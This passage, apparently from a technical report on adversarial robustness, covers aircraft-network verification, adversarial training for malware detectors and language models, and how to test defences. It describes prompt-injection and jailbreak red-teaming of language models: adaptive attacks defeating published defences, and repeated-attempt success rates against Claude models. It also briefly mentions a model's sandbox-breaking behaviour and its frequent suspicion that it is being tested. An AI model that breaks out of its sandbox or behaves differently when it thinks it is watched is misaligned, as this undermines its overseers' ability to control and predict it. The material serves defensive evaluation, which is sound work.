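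The prototype has 45 networks, one for each combination of five previous instructions and nine values for the time until the aircraft are too close in altitude. Each network has 300 ReLUs and only five inputs, which describe the distance, angles and speeds of the two aircraft. The output is either advice to turn or "clear of conflict".

Katz and colleagues proved several properties of these networks. For example, a network always reports "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft is far enough away, and never does so if the other aircraft is close and on a collision course. Their tool, Reluplex, searches for an input that violates the property. It lets its trial values temporarily violate some of the ReLUs, repairs them one at a time, and splits a ReLU into two cases only when the repairs fail. If it exhausts the possibilities without finding such an input, the property holds for every input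 in the range.

Proofs about these networks can take anywhere from seconds to hours. *Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)* (2020) compared four tools on one safety property. Proving it for two networks took between 9 and 366 seconds, depending on the network and tool. Two other networks violated the property, and every tool detected this in under seven seconds.

Proving that one network behaves correctly does not guarantee that aircraft will stay apart, because the system switches between networks as the aircraft move, and a series of individually reasonable instructions could still lead to a collision. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) analysed the networks together with the motion of the aircraft and found the compressed system unsafe. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) proved that two complete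 systems were safe, but they were simplified, open-source versions inspired by early ACAS X designs.

All of these studies concern prototypes or stand-ins. They show that engineers can verify networks of this size, but they aren't evidence that any aircraft in service relies on a verified network.

### Safe behaviour and resistance to attackers

A proof of safe behaviour covers every input in a range, whether the input comes from normal flight, a faulty sensor or an attacker. But it guarantees safety only if the inputs describe the real situation. If an attacker fakes a signal so that a nearby aircraft appears to be far away, the network will correctly output "clear of conflict" for those inputs, so the proof still holds even though the aircraft is in danger.

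Proving resistance to an attacker means proving a different statement, such as that no false reading within a stated limit can change the instruction. Katz and colleagues proved this for small changes to some inputs. Such a proof is useful only if the attacker can't make larger changes, so engineers also need to protect the sensors and signals.

A network can also fail a robustness test without being unsafe. *DeepSafe* (2017) searched 40 groups of similar inputs to one ACAS Xu network, allowing up to 12 hours per group, and found small changes that altered the network's instruction in six groups. Experts on the system judged these unimportant borderline cases. A small change to the input can switch the instruction without causing harm when two instructions are almost equally good.

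### What aviation authorities require

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has studied formal verification as a way to support the approval of machine learning. *IPC Project ForMuLA*, its 2023 report with the manufacturer Collins Aerospace, applied formal verification to a network that estimates how long mechanical bearings will last. An airline would use the estimates for maintenance on the ground, so a mistake would not directly affect an aircraft in flight. The report found that formal verification could provide evidence of robustness and intended behaviour, but that the tools needed further development to handle larger models.

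Collins has also supplied networks for this kind of task to the verification competition. The networks have up to 262,000 parameters and 800 inputs. One of the properties to prove is that the output stays within a set range when faults or attackers change up to 16 sensor readings by as much as 40%.

EASA has not yet finalised its rules for AI. It published its first proposal in November 2025, and comments closed in March 2026. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reports that the agency had still not responded to the comments in September and that a second proposal will adapt the rules to particular areas of aviation. A summary that EASA (2026) prepared for other aviation authorities that month lists robustness testing among the evidence developers should provide, in proportion to the risk. It doesn't mention formal proof, so developers can't assume that a proof will be required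 or sufficient.

The industry standard is also late. SAE International and EUROCAE (2025), two bodies that write aviation standards, planned to publish their joint guidelines for machine learning in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now lists the document, ED-324, as a draft due on 31 December 2026. The same group's separate report on information security for AI in aviation is also still a draft. A manufacturer that follows ED-324 will probably need that report, or other security guidance, to deal with deliberate attacks.

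## Moving a technique from one field to another

Adversarial training took its standard form in work on photographs, which suit it unusually well because pixels can change by tiny amounts and researchers can use the gradient to find a damaging change quickly. Files and text suit it less well, since changing one byte can stop a program from running and words can't change by tiny amounts as pixels can.

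A team that wants to use the method in a new field therefore has to rebuild most of it. The table lists the steps for three kinds of input.

| Step | Photographs | Malware | Text that an AI assistant reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. State what the attacker can change | Every pixel, by a little | Anything that leaves the malware working | Any words in an email or web page |
| 2. Keep only realisable attacks | Changes that survive printing and a camera | Files that still run and do their damage | Text that someone could actually send |
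| 3. Build a fast attack generator | Small steps along the gradient | Edits from a list of safe changes | A search over words, or a cheaper substitute |
| 4. Settle the correct label | The original label | Still malware | A good response to the user's real request |
| 5. Measure the accuracy cost | Errors on ordinary pictures | Detection at a fixed false-alarm rate | Ordinary tasks and needless refusals |
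| 6. Retest from scratch | New attacks on the finished model | New attacks, including other kinds of edit | New attacks written against the new model |

For malware, a list of permitted kinds of change largely replaces the perturbation budget, because the altered program has to work but does not have to resemble the original.

Limiting how much a photograph can be altered ensures that its label stays correct, but an altered malware file keeps its label only if it still works. If the generator breaks the file and the training data still labels it malware, the model learns to flag harmless files. An assistant's responses are judged as better or worse instead of being checked against a label, so Google had to generate a suitable response to each attack when it trained Gemini.

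To measure the loss in accuracy fairly, the team needs a comparison model trained on the same data and for the same amount of training, but without attacks.

### Hardening a commercial antivirus model

Cortellazzi, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues worked through these steps in *How to Train your Antivirus*, using a model that a security company supplied from its commercial antivirus. The model's input is a report of what a program did, not the program itself. The report covers 150 seconds in a sandbox, an isolated computer for running suspicious files. It has 13 categories, such as the files the program opened, the commands it ran and the Windows functions it used.

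Ordinary adversarial training doesn't work directly on such reports. Following the gradient changes the numbers inside the model, and the new numbers usually don't correspond to any program that could exist. The reports also range in length from about ten words or symbols to hundreds of thousands, so no single budget suits them all.

The researchers therefore began with what an attacker could do to a finished program without its source code. Such an attacker can add entries to any category by making the program do extra things, and can rename files, commands and most other items. The researchers ruled out swapping one Windows function for another, which might break the program, and removing entries, which would usually mean rewriting it.

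They then used reinforcement learning to train an attacker that makes these edits. At each step, the attacker chose a type of edit, a category, and some new text, which could be a random string, an English word, or an entry common in harmless programs. It earned a reward when the antivirus model's malware score fell. If the attacker renamed "malicious.exe" to "hello.exe", the software changed the name throughout the report, because a real program that created one file and then tried to run another would fail.

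The researchers edited the reports directly, which took about 45 hours, because building and running a new program after every edit would have taken about seven years. A defender can skip building the programs because the model requires only the reports that altered programs would produce, but an attacker still has to build the program. Editing the reports directly works only if the editing rules are right, and the researchers checked them by hand on only a handful of running programs.

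In each of 15 training rounds, a new attacker produced altered reports, and the model trained on them alongside the originals, with the correct labels. The researchers then trained another attacker from scratch and tested it on reports that neither it nor the model had seen. The table gives the results for telling malware from harmless programs.

| Training | Attack success, up to 1,000 edits | Attack success, up to 2,000 edits | Clean accuracy |
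|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 73.8% | 80.2% | 99.0% |
| Adversarial, using gradients | 72.2% | 71.8% | 99.1% |
| Adversarial, using reinforcement learning | 0% | 1.6% | 99.1% |

The average report has about 1,000 entries, so these are generous budgets. The original model often failed after as few as ten edits.

Clean accuracy rose slightly with both kinds of adversarial training. The 15 extra rounds of training may explain this, so the increase isn't good evidence that learning from attacks made the model more accurate. The paper also gives no false-alarm rate, which an antivirus company would need before using the model.

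The malware came from only three families, which the researchers chose because their malicious behaviour doesn't require an internet connection. The final attacker could also make only the same edits as the attackers used in training. Its failure is strong evidence that the defence withstands those edits, but little evidence that it withstands others, such as removing suspicious behaviour. The paper's theorem on guaranteed robustness assumes the best possible attacker, and reinforcement learning can't confirm that it has found one, so the theorem doesn't guarantee the 0% measured in the test.

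It is unknown whether the company deployed the hardened model. The researchers describe the original model as part of a widely known antivirus, but they report the hardened version only as an experiment.

Retraining a malware detector over many rounds seems to protect it better than retraining it once. *Adversarial Co-Evolution of Malware and Detection Models* (Jurečková, Jureček and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches, using attacks that alter working Windows programs. Ordinary detectors and those retrained once often stayed vulnerable, with evasion rates as high as 90%. Repeated rounds cut the rate to between 0% and 1.89%. The study covered only three malware families and tested each separately.

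### Whether the training attacks have to be realistic

A much larger study of Android malware found that whether a team should train only on realisable attacks, as the antivirus results suggest, depends on the model and on how apps are represented. For *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training on Malware Classifiers*, Bostani, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2024) built a test framework called Rubik and spent more than six months training over 1,000 models, varying the data, the features, the type of model, and the strength, number and realism of the attacks.

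Two of the attacks changed only the model's numerical input. The other two, PK-Greedy and EvadeDroid, corresponded to changes in working apps. PK-Greedy requires full knowledge of the model, while EvadeDroid requires none.

The DREBIN feature set describes an app with a very long list of properties, most of which any one app lacks. A neural network that used these features and trained on PK-Greedy learned to resist that attack but little else. Counting only the robustness that training added, it scored 63.6% against PK-Greedy and 0.3% against EvadeDroid. Training the network on JSMA, one of the unrealistic attacks, clearly worked better overall, with scores of 59.3% against PK-Greedy and 48.4% against EvadeDroid.

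But with RAMDA, a shorter and denser set of features, neural networks and decision trees trained on EvadeDroid resisted both realistic attacks well. Bostani and colleagues explain that training can uncover more of a model's weak spots when there are fewer features to explore.

Training on realistic attacks had a more consistent advantage in clean accuracy. The F1 score of a linear model with DREBIN features fell from 86.1 to 72.6 after training on an unrealistic gradient attack, but only to 85.1 after training on the realistic PK-Greedy attack. Neural networks lost little with either kind of attack. The original DREBIN network's score rose slightly, from 88.9 to 89.7 with the gradient attack and to 89.1 with PK-Greedy.

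However, a realistic example took more than 200 seconds to generate, while an unrealistic one took less than a tenth of a second. Producing 50,000 realistic examples one after another would take almost four months. Bostani and colleagues cut the time per example to about one second by working out in advance how each change to an app would alter its features, much as the antivirus researchers edited reports instead of programs. Even so, training a neural network on PK-Greedy could take 15 hours for one pass through the data.

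The second step therefore applies more strictly to testing than to training. An unrealistic attack can be worth training on if the finished model resists realistic ones. Testing also needs more than one realistic attack, because the best-informed attacker isn't always the most dangerous. Many of the neural networks resisted PK-Greedy better than they resisted EvadeDroid, although EvadeDroid was given no information about them, because the two attacks change apps in different ways.

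### Protection against one attack but not another

Li, Akil and Bertino (2026) give the clearest warning about borrowed defences in *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* They studied a Windows malware detector that converts each program into an image and classifies it with ResNet-18, a network first trained on photographs. To keep up with new malware, the detector is retrained every month on a fixed set of older files and 500 newly labelled ones.

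Because the detector works on pictures, the researchers could adapt DART, a defence that trains image classifiers on pictures altered by projected gradient descent. They also trained versions of the detector on the output of MalGuise, an attack that inserts instructions into a program without changing what it does. MalGuise has access only to the detector's score.

| Training attacks | Success of gradient attack on the picture | Success of MalGuise on the program | Unaltered malware detected | Hours per monthly update |
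|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 12.9% | 70.3% | 0.24 |
| Gradient attacks on old and new files | 3.2% | 13.8% | 66.6% | 0.90 |
| MalGuise on new files only | 100% | 5.1% | 70.0% | 0.76 |
| MalGuise on old and new files | 100% | 3.2% | 31.3% | 18.40 |

Training against one attack did not protect against the other, and the best defence also differed between them. Including the older files was essential against the gradient attack, but with MalGuise it reduced the detector's ability to find ordinary malware by more than half and added less than two percentage points of protection.

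The drop from 12.9% to 5.1% against MalGuise is probably worth more to a customer than the much larger drop from 100% to 3.2% against the gradient attack. MalGuise produces working programs, whereas the gradient attack alters the whole image, and the result usually won't correspond to a program that runs. A team that followed the second step would choose its defence by the MalGuise figures.

The protection held only for small attack budgets, even against gradient attacks. Quadrupling the budget raised the attack success rate against the model in the second row from 3.2% to 75.9%.

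The MalGuise figures also need some caution. Li and colleagues attacked only malware that all nine of their models had detected, so the samples were the easiest to recognise. The same attack succeeded more than 90% of the time against an older detector that reads bytes directly. The newer detector's design seems to reduce the effect of small local changes, and an attack built for it might succeed more often.

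Li and colleagues suggest running a model of each kind and flagging any file that either rejects, but they haven't tested this combination. As with the paired monotonic and ordinary classifiers, the two models' false alarms would add up unless both used stricter thresholds.

### When adversarial training was a way to raise accuracy

From 2019 to 2022, some researchers used adversarial training to make models more accurate on ordinary inputs. This work is now mainly of historical interest, but it shows that adversarial training doesn't always reduce accuracy on those inputs.

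In *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition* (2019), Xie, Tan and colleagues addressed a common problem with standard adversarial training, which had lowered a medium-sized image classifier's accuracy on ImageNet from 81.7% to 78.2%. They suspected batch normalisation, a component that rescales the values inside a network using the average and spread of the current batch of pictures. Altered pictures have different averages from clean ones, so mixing the two gives an average and spread that suit neither.

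AdvProp keeps a separate set of batch normalization statistics for adversarially altered images and shares all the other weights. After training, it discards the extra set. AdvProp raised the accuracy of EfficientNet-B7, one of the best image classifiers of the time, from 84.5% to 85.2%. A larger version reached 85.5%, beating a model trained on 3.5 billion Instagram images. Small networks gained at most 0.4 percentage points.

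Generating the attacks increased the computation needed for training, and *Fast AdvProp* (2022) tried to reduce it. AdvProp was meant to improve accuracy on clean images, not to defend against attacks, and the finished network keeps only the batch-normalisation statistics for clean images.

Language researchers altered *embeddings*, the lists of numbers that a model uses to represent words, which can change by tiny amounts, unlike the words themselves. *FreeLB* (2019) used this method to improve language understanding and stated that it did not aim to produce real adversarial examples. *DeBERTa* (2020) introduced a language model and a variant of the method called SiFT, which trains the model to give the same answer whether or not its embeddings are altered. Embeddings differ in size from word to word, which made training unstable in large models, so SiFT first puts them on a common scale.

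With SiFT, the largest DeBERTa model scored 89.9 on SuperGLUE, a set of language tests, and became the first single model to beat the human score of 89.8. But DeBERTa also had a new design, and the paper gives no score for the same model without SiFT, so it is unclear how much the adversarial training contributed. *A Novel DeBERTa-based Model for Financial Question Answering Task* (2022), by the winners of a contest in answering financial questions, still lists SiFT among its methods.

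Training models on altered embeddings improved their accuracy but didn't make them much more secure. *Virtual Data Augmentation* (2021) reported that this kind of training was not very effective against real attacks on text. In *Impact of Adversarial Training on Robustness and Generalizability of Language Models*, Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues (2022) found that altering embeddings helped models more with new ordinary text, while altering the words themselves made them more robust.

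It is unknown whether developers of current models still use adversarial training to raise ordinary accuracy. Researchers still alter embeddings, but their main purpose is again security.

### Making attacks on text cheap enough for training

Finding an attack in words is slow. If a model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and the attacker controls 20 tokens of the input, there are a million ways to change one token. The attacker has to try many of these changes, pick one and repeat the process. Adversarial training needs new attacks throughout, so this search has to be run many times. In embedding space, a single gradient calculation gives a useful direction for changing all the embedding values at once.

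Xhonneux (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, trained language models to resist jailbreaks by perturbing the embeddings of harmful requests, rather than their words, and teaching the models to respond safely anyway. The training also used ordinary data to keep the models useful. Finding these perturbations took orders of magnitude less computation than finding attacks in words. Five models with 2 to 7 billion parameters became substantially more robust to three kinds of text attack that they hadn't trained on.

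Latent adversarial training alters the values in a model's middle layers instead. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) applied it to language models. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (2026) describes the technique's aim as triggering failures from inside the model so that training can correct them.

An email cannot contain a perturbed embedding, so these attacks are not realisable. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) offers a mathematical explanation of why training on them can still help defend against jailbreaks. For a simplified language model, it derives an upper bound on the damage from jailbreak text, and this bound falls as the perturbations used in training grow.

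The shortcut worked less well for prompt injection. *SecPO* (2026) tested six versions of it on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. After training, attacks succeeded between 2.2% and 7.0% of the time, compared with 1.8% for a model trained on a fixed set of text attacks. The researchers went back to text attacks, partly because real attackers have to use text. Google's published procedure for Gemini also used text.

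These results come from different models and different kinds of attack, so they don't contradict each other. But a team can't assume that a shortcut that works for jailbreaks will work for prompt injection. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that MixAT, a compromise that trains on both kinds of attack, performs better than training on embedding attacks alone and takes about as long.

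### What helps techniques spread and what stops them

People carry techniques between fields. Milad Nasr and Andreas Terzis worked on both the Gmail study (Nasr et al.) and the Gemini study (Shi et al.). The Gmail team attacked files with a method first developed for language models. Jacopo Cortellazzi, Fabio Pierazzi and Lorenzo Cavallaro worked on both the antivirus model and Rubik.

Published code and common model designs also make it easier to move a technique between fields. Li and colleagues could build their defence on a public code library for image classifiers because their detector used an image network. The defence transferred easily but did not reliably protect against altered programs.

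Even within one field, researchers may not notice that they share a problem. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) argues that researchers separately study attacks on search engines, chatbots and the models that grade chatbots' answers, even though many of these attacks work in similar ways. HotFlip, for example, began as a way to fool text classifiers by replacing words, and others later used it to write passages that search systems rank too highly.

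The biggest obstacle is often the lack of a tool for generating attacks. Bostani and colleagues could study only feature sets for which someone had already built a realistic attack, because building one for other feature sets remains an open problem. A company with an unusual model may have to build its own attack before it can train or even test a defence.

Private data is another obstacle. Malware is easy to collect, but a detector also needs many varied harmless programs, which Cortellazzi and colleagues found much harder to obtain. They published their reports on 26,200 programs, which lets others repeat the work, but a company's customers may run very different software.

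A technique can transfer successfully to a new field and still be useless in practice because errors have different consequences there. Li and colleagues tested their detectors at false-alarm rates of 0.5%, 1% and 2%. Even at the lowest rate, a detector would block 5,000 of every million harmless files. An antivirus company that needed a lower rate would have to test the defence again.

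## Checking that a deployed defence works

A company that has chosen a defence, or adapted one from another field, still has to test whether it stops someone trying to get past it. Doing the checks below in order saves work, because a defence that fails an early check doesn't need the later ones.

1. Write down the threat model, including how many attempts an attacker gets, before seeing any results. Otherwise it is tempting to narrow it afterwards to the attacks that failed.
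2. Replay known attacks. This takes little effort, but passing proves little.
3. Run new adaptive attacks on the finished defence.
4. Test the whole product as well as the model, with the filters, permissions and settings that customers will have.
5. Measure clean accuracy and false alarms at the same settings as in the attack tests.
6. Repeat all of this after every update to the model or the software around it.

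A certificate can replace the attack tests only for alterations within its stated limit.

### Hidden gradients

Most white-box attacks rely on gradients, so a defence can stop them by making the gradients useless. Researchers call this *gradient masking*. It makes the model look robust without removing its weakness.

The toy malware classifier from the first section shows how this happens. It scores a file at 2x₁ − x₂ and flags any file that scores above zero. Suppose the company adds a step that rounds both features to the nearest tenth. The malicious file with features (0.6, 0.4) still scores 0.8, but rounding now removes any tiny change to either feature. The gradient is therefore zero, so an attack that relies on it has no direction to follow. The company concludes that the file can't evade detection. But changing the features to (0.3, 0.7), as in the first section, still lowers the score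 to −0.1, because rounding leaves those values unchanged.

Testers can look for two warning signs. One is a black-box attack that does better than a white-box attack, which shouldn't happen because an attacker with full knowledge of the model can also use any black-box attack. The other is accuracy that stays high however much the attack is allowed to change the input. An attack that can replace an image with any other image should succeed, so if it fails, something is wrong with the attack.

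AUTO-ART, the testing tool that Talluri built, checks for gradient masking before it runs any compute-intensive attacks. It looks for large gradients, gradients that are sensitive to noise, and a gap between white-box and black-box results, and flags a defence if it finds at least two of these. The reported detection rate is 92%, but Talluri chose the threshold for the main signal to reach that rate on 12 known cases, so the figure doesn't come from an independent test. A flag is a good reason to investigate, but a defence that isn't flagged may still mask gradients. The tool would miss the rounding example, where the gradients are zero and only the gap between white-box and black-box results would show up.

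### Other common testing errors

Talluri also reviewed nine sources on testing from 2020 to 2026 and found the same errors recurring. The largest piece of evidence is a 2020 study by Croce and Hein, who retested more than 50 defended models with a standard set of attacks. Robust accuracy was lower than first reported in all but one case, often by more than ten percentage points.

One frequent error is to test a single kind of alteration. A model that resists small changes to every pixel may fail when an attacker makes large changes to a few. Talluri tested ten published CIFAR10 models with several kinds of change. Compared with the usual test, robust accuracy was 12.3 percentage points lower on average across the kinds, and 23.5 points lower for the worst kind. (The paper's abstract gives 23.5 points as the gap between the average and the worst kind, but its results put that gap at 11.2.)

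Defences that use randomness need repeated tests on the same input. Suppose each altered picture gets past a randomised purifier one time in five. A tester who tries each picture once will record a 20% attack success rate, but an attacker who sends the same picture ten times has an 89% chance of success. Talluri recommends at least 50 random draws for each defence of this kind. Certification software also needs checking, because other researchers have found bugs in three established verifiers.

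Talluri, an independent researcher working alone, chose the review's sources for their relevance to testing and built a tool to fix the problems they describe. The review is useful as a list of mistakes to avoid, but it can't show how often companies make them.

### Published defences that failed

Researchers have been breaking each other's defences for about a decade. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) states that variants of simple, known attacks regularly defeat defences published at leading conferences. It cites studies by Athalye and colleagues (2018) and Tramèr and colleagues (2020) as examples. According to Talluri, the 2018 study broke seven defences from a single conference.

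*The Attacker Moves Second* found the same problem in defences for language models. Its researchers, including several from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked twelve defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. These defences work by adding instructions to the model's input, training the model on attacks, filtering inputs or outputs, or using a hidden check. Most were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

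Attacks from a fixed set succeeded 2% of the time against Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, but adaptive attacks succeeded 96% of the time. The most resistant of four filters still failed 71% of the time. MELON, a defence that relies on a hidden check, failed 76% of the time against an attacker who didn't know its design and 95% against one who did, so keeping the design secret helped only a little.

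People were also better than software at finding attacks. In a contest with more than 500 participants, people collectively succeeded in every scenario in a selected subset, while an automated search succeeded in 69% of those scenarios. The comparison favours the people, because hundreds of them were competing with one program. Still, a company that has run only automated attacks should treat a passing result as provisional.

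These results show that the defences can be broken, but not how difficult this would be for a real attacker. The researchers deliberately allowed large amounts of computing power, and their automated attack on the filters used confidence scores that a real attacker might not have. They accept that filters can be useful against unsophisticated attackers.

### Why a success rate needs its number of attempts

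If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

Anthropic reports that prompt injections from Gray Swan's benchmark succeed in 0.2% of single attempts against Claude Opus 5 and 0.5% against Opus 4.8. If attempts were independent, at least one of 15 would succeed 3.0% of the time against Opus 5 and 7.2% of the time against Opus 4.8. The reported rates within 15 attempts are lower, at 2.0% and 5.5%.

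The table shows the same comparison for two older models. The Opus 4.5 figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and the Opus 4.6 figures from VentureBeat.

| Model and test | One attempt | Number of attempts | Predicted if independent | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, Gray Swan benchmark | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Opus 4.8, Gray Swan benchmark | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
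| Opus 4.5, earlier Gray Swan test | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5, earlier Gray Swan test | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | 200 | over 99.9% | 78.6% |

Rounding doesn't explain the difference. Even if the true single-attempt rate for Opus 5 were 0.15%, independent attempts would succeed 2.2% of the time.

The likely explanation is that successes cluster in a few scenarios. Suppose a model is vulnerable in only four scenarios out of 100, and each attempt there succeeds 5% of the time. The average single-attempt success rate across all 100 is then 0.2%. With 15 attempts per scenario, an attacker has a 54% chance of succeeding at least once in any given vulnerable scenario and no chance in the others. The average is 2.1%, close to what Anthropic reported. More attempts cannot raise that average above 4%, whereas the formula for independent attempts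 gives 86% after 1,000.

Anthropic's coding test of Opus 5 shows the same pattern. The attacker made 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios, and 0.56% of all attempts succeeded. Attacks succeeded at least once in 13 scenarios, compared with the roughly 27 expected if every attempt had the same chance of success. This is reassuring for most users but not for those whose work resembles one of the 13, so a buyer needs to know which scenarios the defence failed in as well as how many.

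### Why a fixed set of attacks isn't enough

Gray Swan's benchmark uses attacks that people have already written in the company's public contests. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes one contest in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The contestants could see the conversation they were interfering with, which real attackers usually can't, but they couldn't follow up after the agent responded.

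For the benchmark, Gray Swan selects attacks that worked on several models and tries them on new ones. These transfer attacks do not exploit weaknesses that only the new model has. An adaptive attacker can study each failure and improve the next attempt, so the chance of success may rise with every try. Dziemian and colleagues warn that fixed security benchmarks soon go out of date, and they plan to hold new contests regularly.

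In July 2026, Anthropic tested Opus 5 against 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios and reported an attack success rate of 2.0% within 15 attempts. By September, the benchmark had grown to 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios, and the reported rate had risen to 4.8%. The test set-up also changed, so the new attacks may not account for the whole rise. The larger set is closer in size to the one OpenAI used for GPT-6 Astra, so 4.8% is probably the better figure for comparing the two models.

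A stronger attacker made a much bigger difference. Gray Swan trained a new version of its automated attacker for longer and on more varied attacks, then ran it on the same 40 coding scenarios. The new attacker had a 90.93% success rate against Opus 5 and succeeded at least once in every scenario. Adding Anthropic's probes cut the rate to 18.21%, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in 200 attempts on every scenario.

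Anthropic considers this attacker unrealistically powerful because it trained on the same scenarios used in the test, and real attackers rarely know their target that well. Some of the requests also went to the older Opus 4.8, although Anthropic confirms that the attacks worked on Opus 5 too. Even so, the low July figure mostly reflected the limits of the attacker that produced it.

The same caution applies to the browser results. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* is based on the test in which no attack succeeded with auto mode on. Anthropic's September retest, which covered 110 scenarios, also found no successful attacks against Opus 5 with auto mode. But the red-teamers had developed those attacks on Opus 4.7. Nobody has published a browser test with an attacker as strong as the new one for coding, so the results don't show that the problem is solved.

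### Testing the product as well as the model

A safeguard against one danger can weaken protection against another. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 uses a classifier to pass requests it flags as related to hacking to Opus 4.8, an older model that is easier to hijack. In the September coding test with the earlier automated attacker, Opus 4.8 handled 95% of the requests that received a valid response. Attacks succeeded 9.26% of the time overall, but none succeeded in the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself.

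A test of Fable 5.1 without the classifier would therefore have missed the product's main weakness. It might also have found weaknesses in the model that the product test could not. The classifier removed the requests that looked most like hacking, so the 369 that remained may have contained milder attacks.

Updates can change this balance without anyone retraining the model to resist attacks. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that in early testing Fable 5.2 blocked about 60% fewer cybersecurity requests than Fable 5.1. Fewer requests should therefore reach Opus 4.8, so the September results are a poor guide to the newer product. Fable 5.2 also suspects more often than other recent Claude models that it is being tested, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. Testers should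 make their scenarios as similar to ordinary work as possible.

It also helps to confirm that a test used its stated settings. Anthropic disclosed that Gray Swan had mistakenly run some earlier tests with the models' reasoning switched on. For the computer-use test, the July card listed an attack success rate of 0.39% for Opus 5 without reasoning. The corrected figure in September was 3.57%, about nine times as high, although other changes to the test may have contributed.

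### Counting errors on both sides

A filter's detection rate and false-alarm rate have to be measured at the same setting. Otherwise, a vendor can make any filter look good by reporting detections at a strict setting and false alarms at a lenient one. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues found that many successful prompt injections look like ordinary business text, so a filter can catch them only by also flagging more harmless text.

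A test also needs enough harmless inputs. If *n* harmless inputs produce no false alarms, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. Showing that a filter wrongly blocks fewer than one file in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 harmless files with no false alarms, and showing fewer than one in 10,000 takes about 30,000.

Testers of language models also have to decide whether each attack worked. They often leave this to another model, which can make mistakes or be fooled itself. *The Attacker Moves Second* checked its successful attacks by hand, and *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), a test of Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, had every apparent success judged again independently. Rechecking apparent successes removes false ones but doesn't find successful attacks that the first judge missed, so testers should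 also read a sample of the apparent failures.

### What to ask a vendor

VentureBeat advises buyers to ask for attack success rates for each way of using an AI agent. These rates can differ widely for the same model. All 200 attack attempts on Opus 4.6 failed in a restricted coding environment, but in a graphical interface the success rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Most of the questions below also apply to malware filters and liveness checks.

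| Question | What a missing answer implies |
|---|---|
| What could the attacker know and change? | The result may not apply to the buyer's attackers. |
| Did the testers know about the defence and adapt to it? | Assume that it has faced only old attacks. |
| What is the success rate after 1, 10 and 100 attempts? | Assume that persistent attackers do much better than the headline figure. |
| What are the results for each kind of attack and each use? | The average may hide a serious weakness. |
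| Which safeguards were on, and does the customer get them by default? | The buyer may get less protection than the vendor tested. |
| What are the clean accuracy and false-alarm rate at those settings? | The defence may work mainly by blocking legitimate use. |
| Which version did the vendor test, and when? | The result may describe a product that no longer exists. |
| Who ran the test, and who chose the attacks? | Treat the result as the vendor's own claim. |

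A vendor may refuse to answer because details can help attackers, so a refusal doesn't prove that the defence is weak. But the vendor could share most of these answers privately, and if it won't, the buyer can commission an independent test. VentureBeat suggests comparing the vendor's claims with independent results for 30 days before extending an agent to more tasks.

### Signs of failure in use

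If a team trained its model on files with up to ten changed bytes, and most of the attacks it now catches change 11 to 15, attackers have probably found the limit. The team can see this by logging the size of each alteration. These logs omit the attacks that the system missed, so people also need to review a random sample of the inputs it accepted. If one accepted input in 1,000 is an attack, a sample of 3,000 has a 95% chance of containing at least one.

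A rise in false alarms is harder to interpret, because ordinary inputs may have changed since training, or staff may have tightened a filter to catch attacks that the model no longer stops. Running the system on a fixed set of harmless inputs helps to tell these apart, because false alarms on that set will rise only if the system has changed. A fall in blocked requests is just as ambiguous, since the filter may be making fewer mistakes or missing more attacks. Anthropic says that Fable 5.2's safeguards are as robust as before, but the drop in blocked requests can't confirm that.

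A model can also get better at resisting old attacks while remaining just as vulnerable to new ones. With Gemini 2.5, for example, an adaptive attack succeeded 94.6% of the time. The risk is greatest when a team trains on each attack it finds and then adds the same attack to its test set. A team could find the problem before an attacker does by keeping some attacks out of training and reporting results for new and old attacks separately.

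## How many organisations use defences, and what stops the rest

No reliable figure exists for the share of organisations that defend their models against adversarial examples. The defences described so far mostly belong to large companies that chose to publish details. Several studies have questioned a wider range of people who work with machine learning, but none measured adoption across industry. How each study recruited its participants also affects how its figures can be interpreted.

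### What the surveys counted

For their 2020 paper, Siva Kumar and colleagues at Microsoft interviewed the developer in charge of building models and the person responsible for security at each of 28 organisations. They write in the introduction that 25 of the 28 lacked the right tools to protect their models. In the detailed results they give 22 out of 25, because three government bodies didn't answer the question satisfactorily. Only three organisations said that they secured their models.

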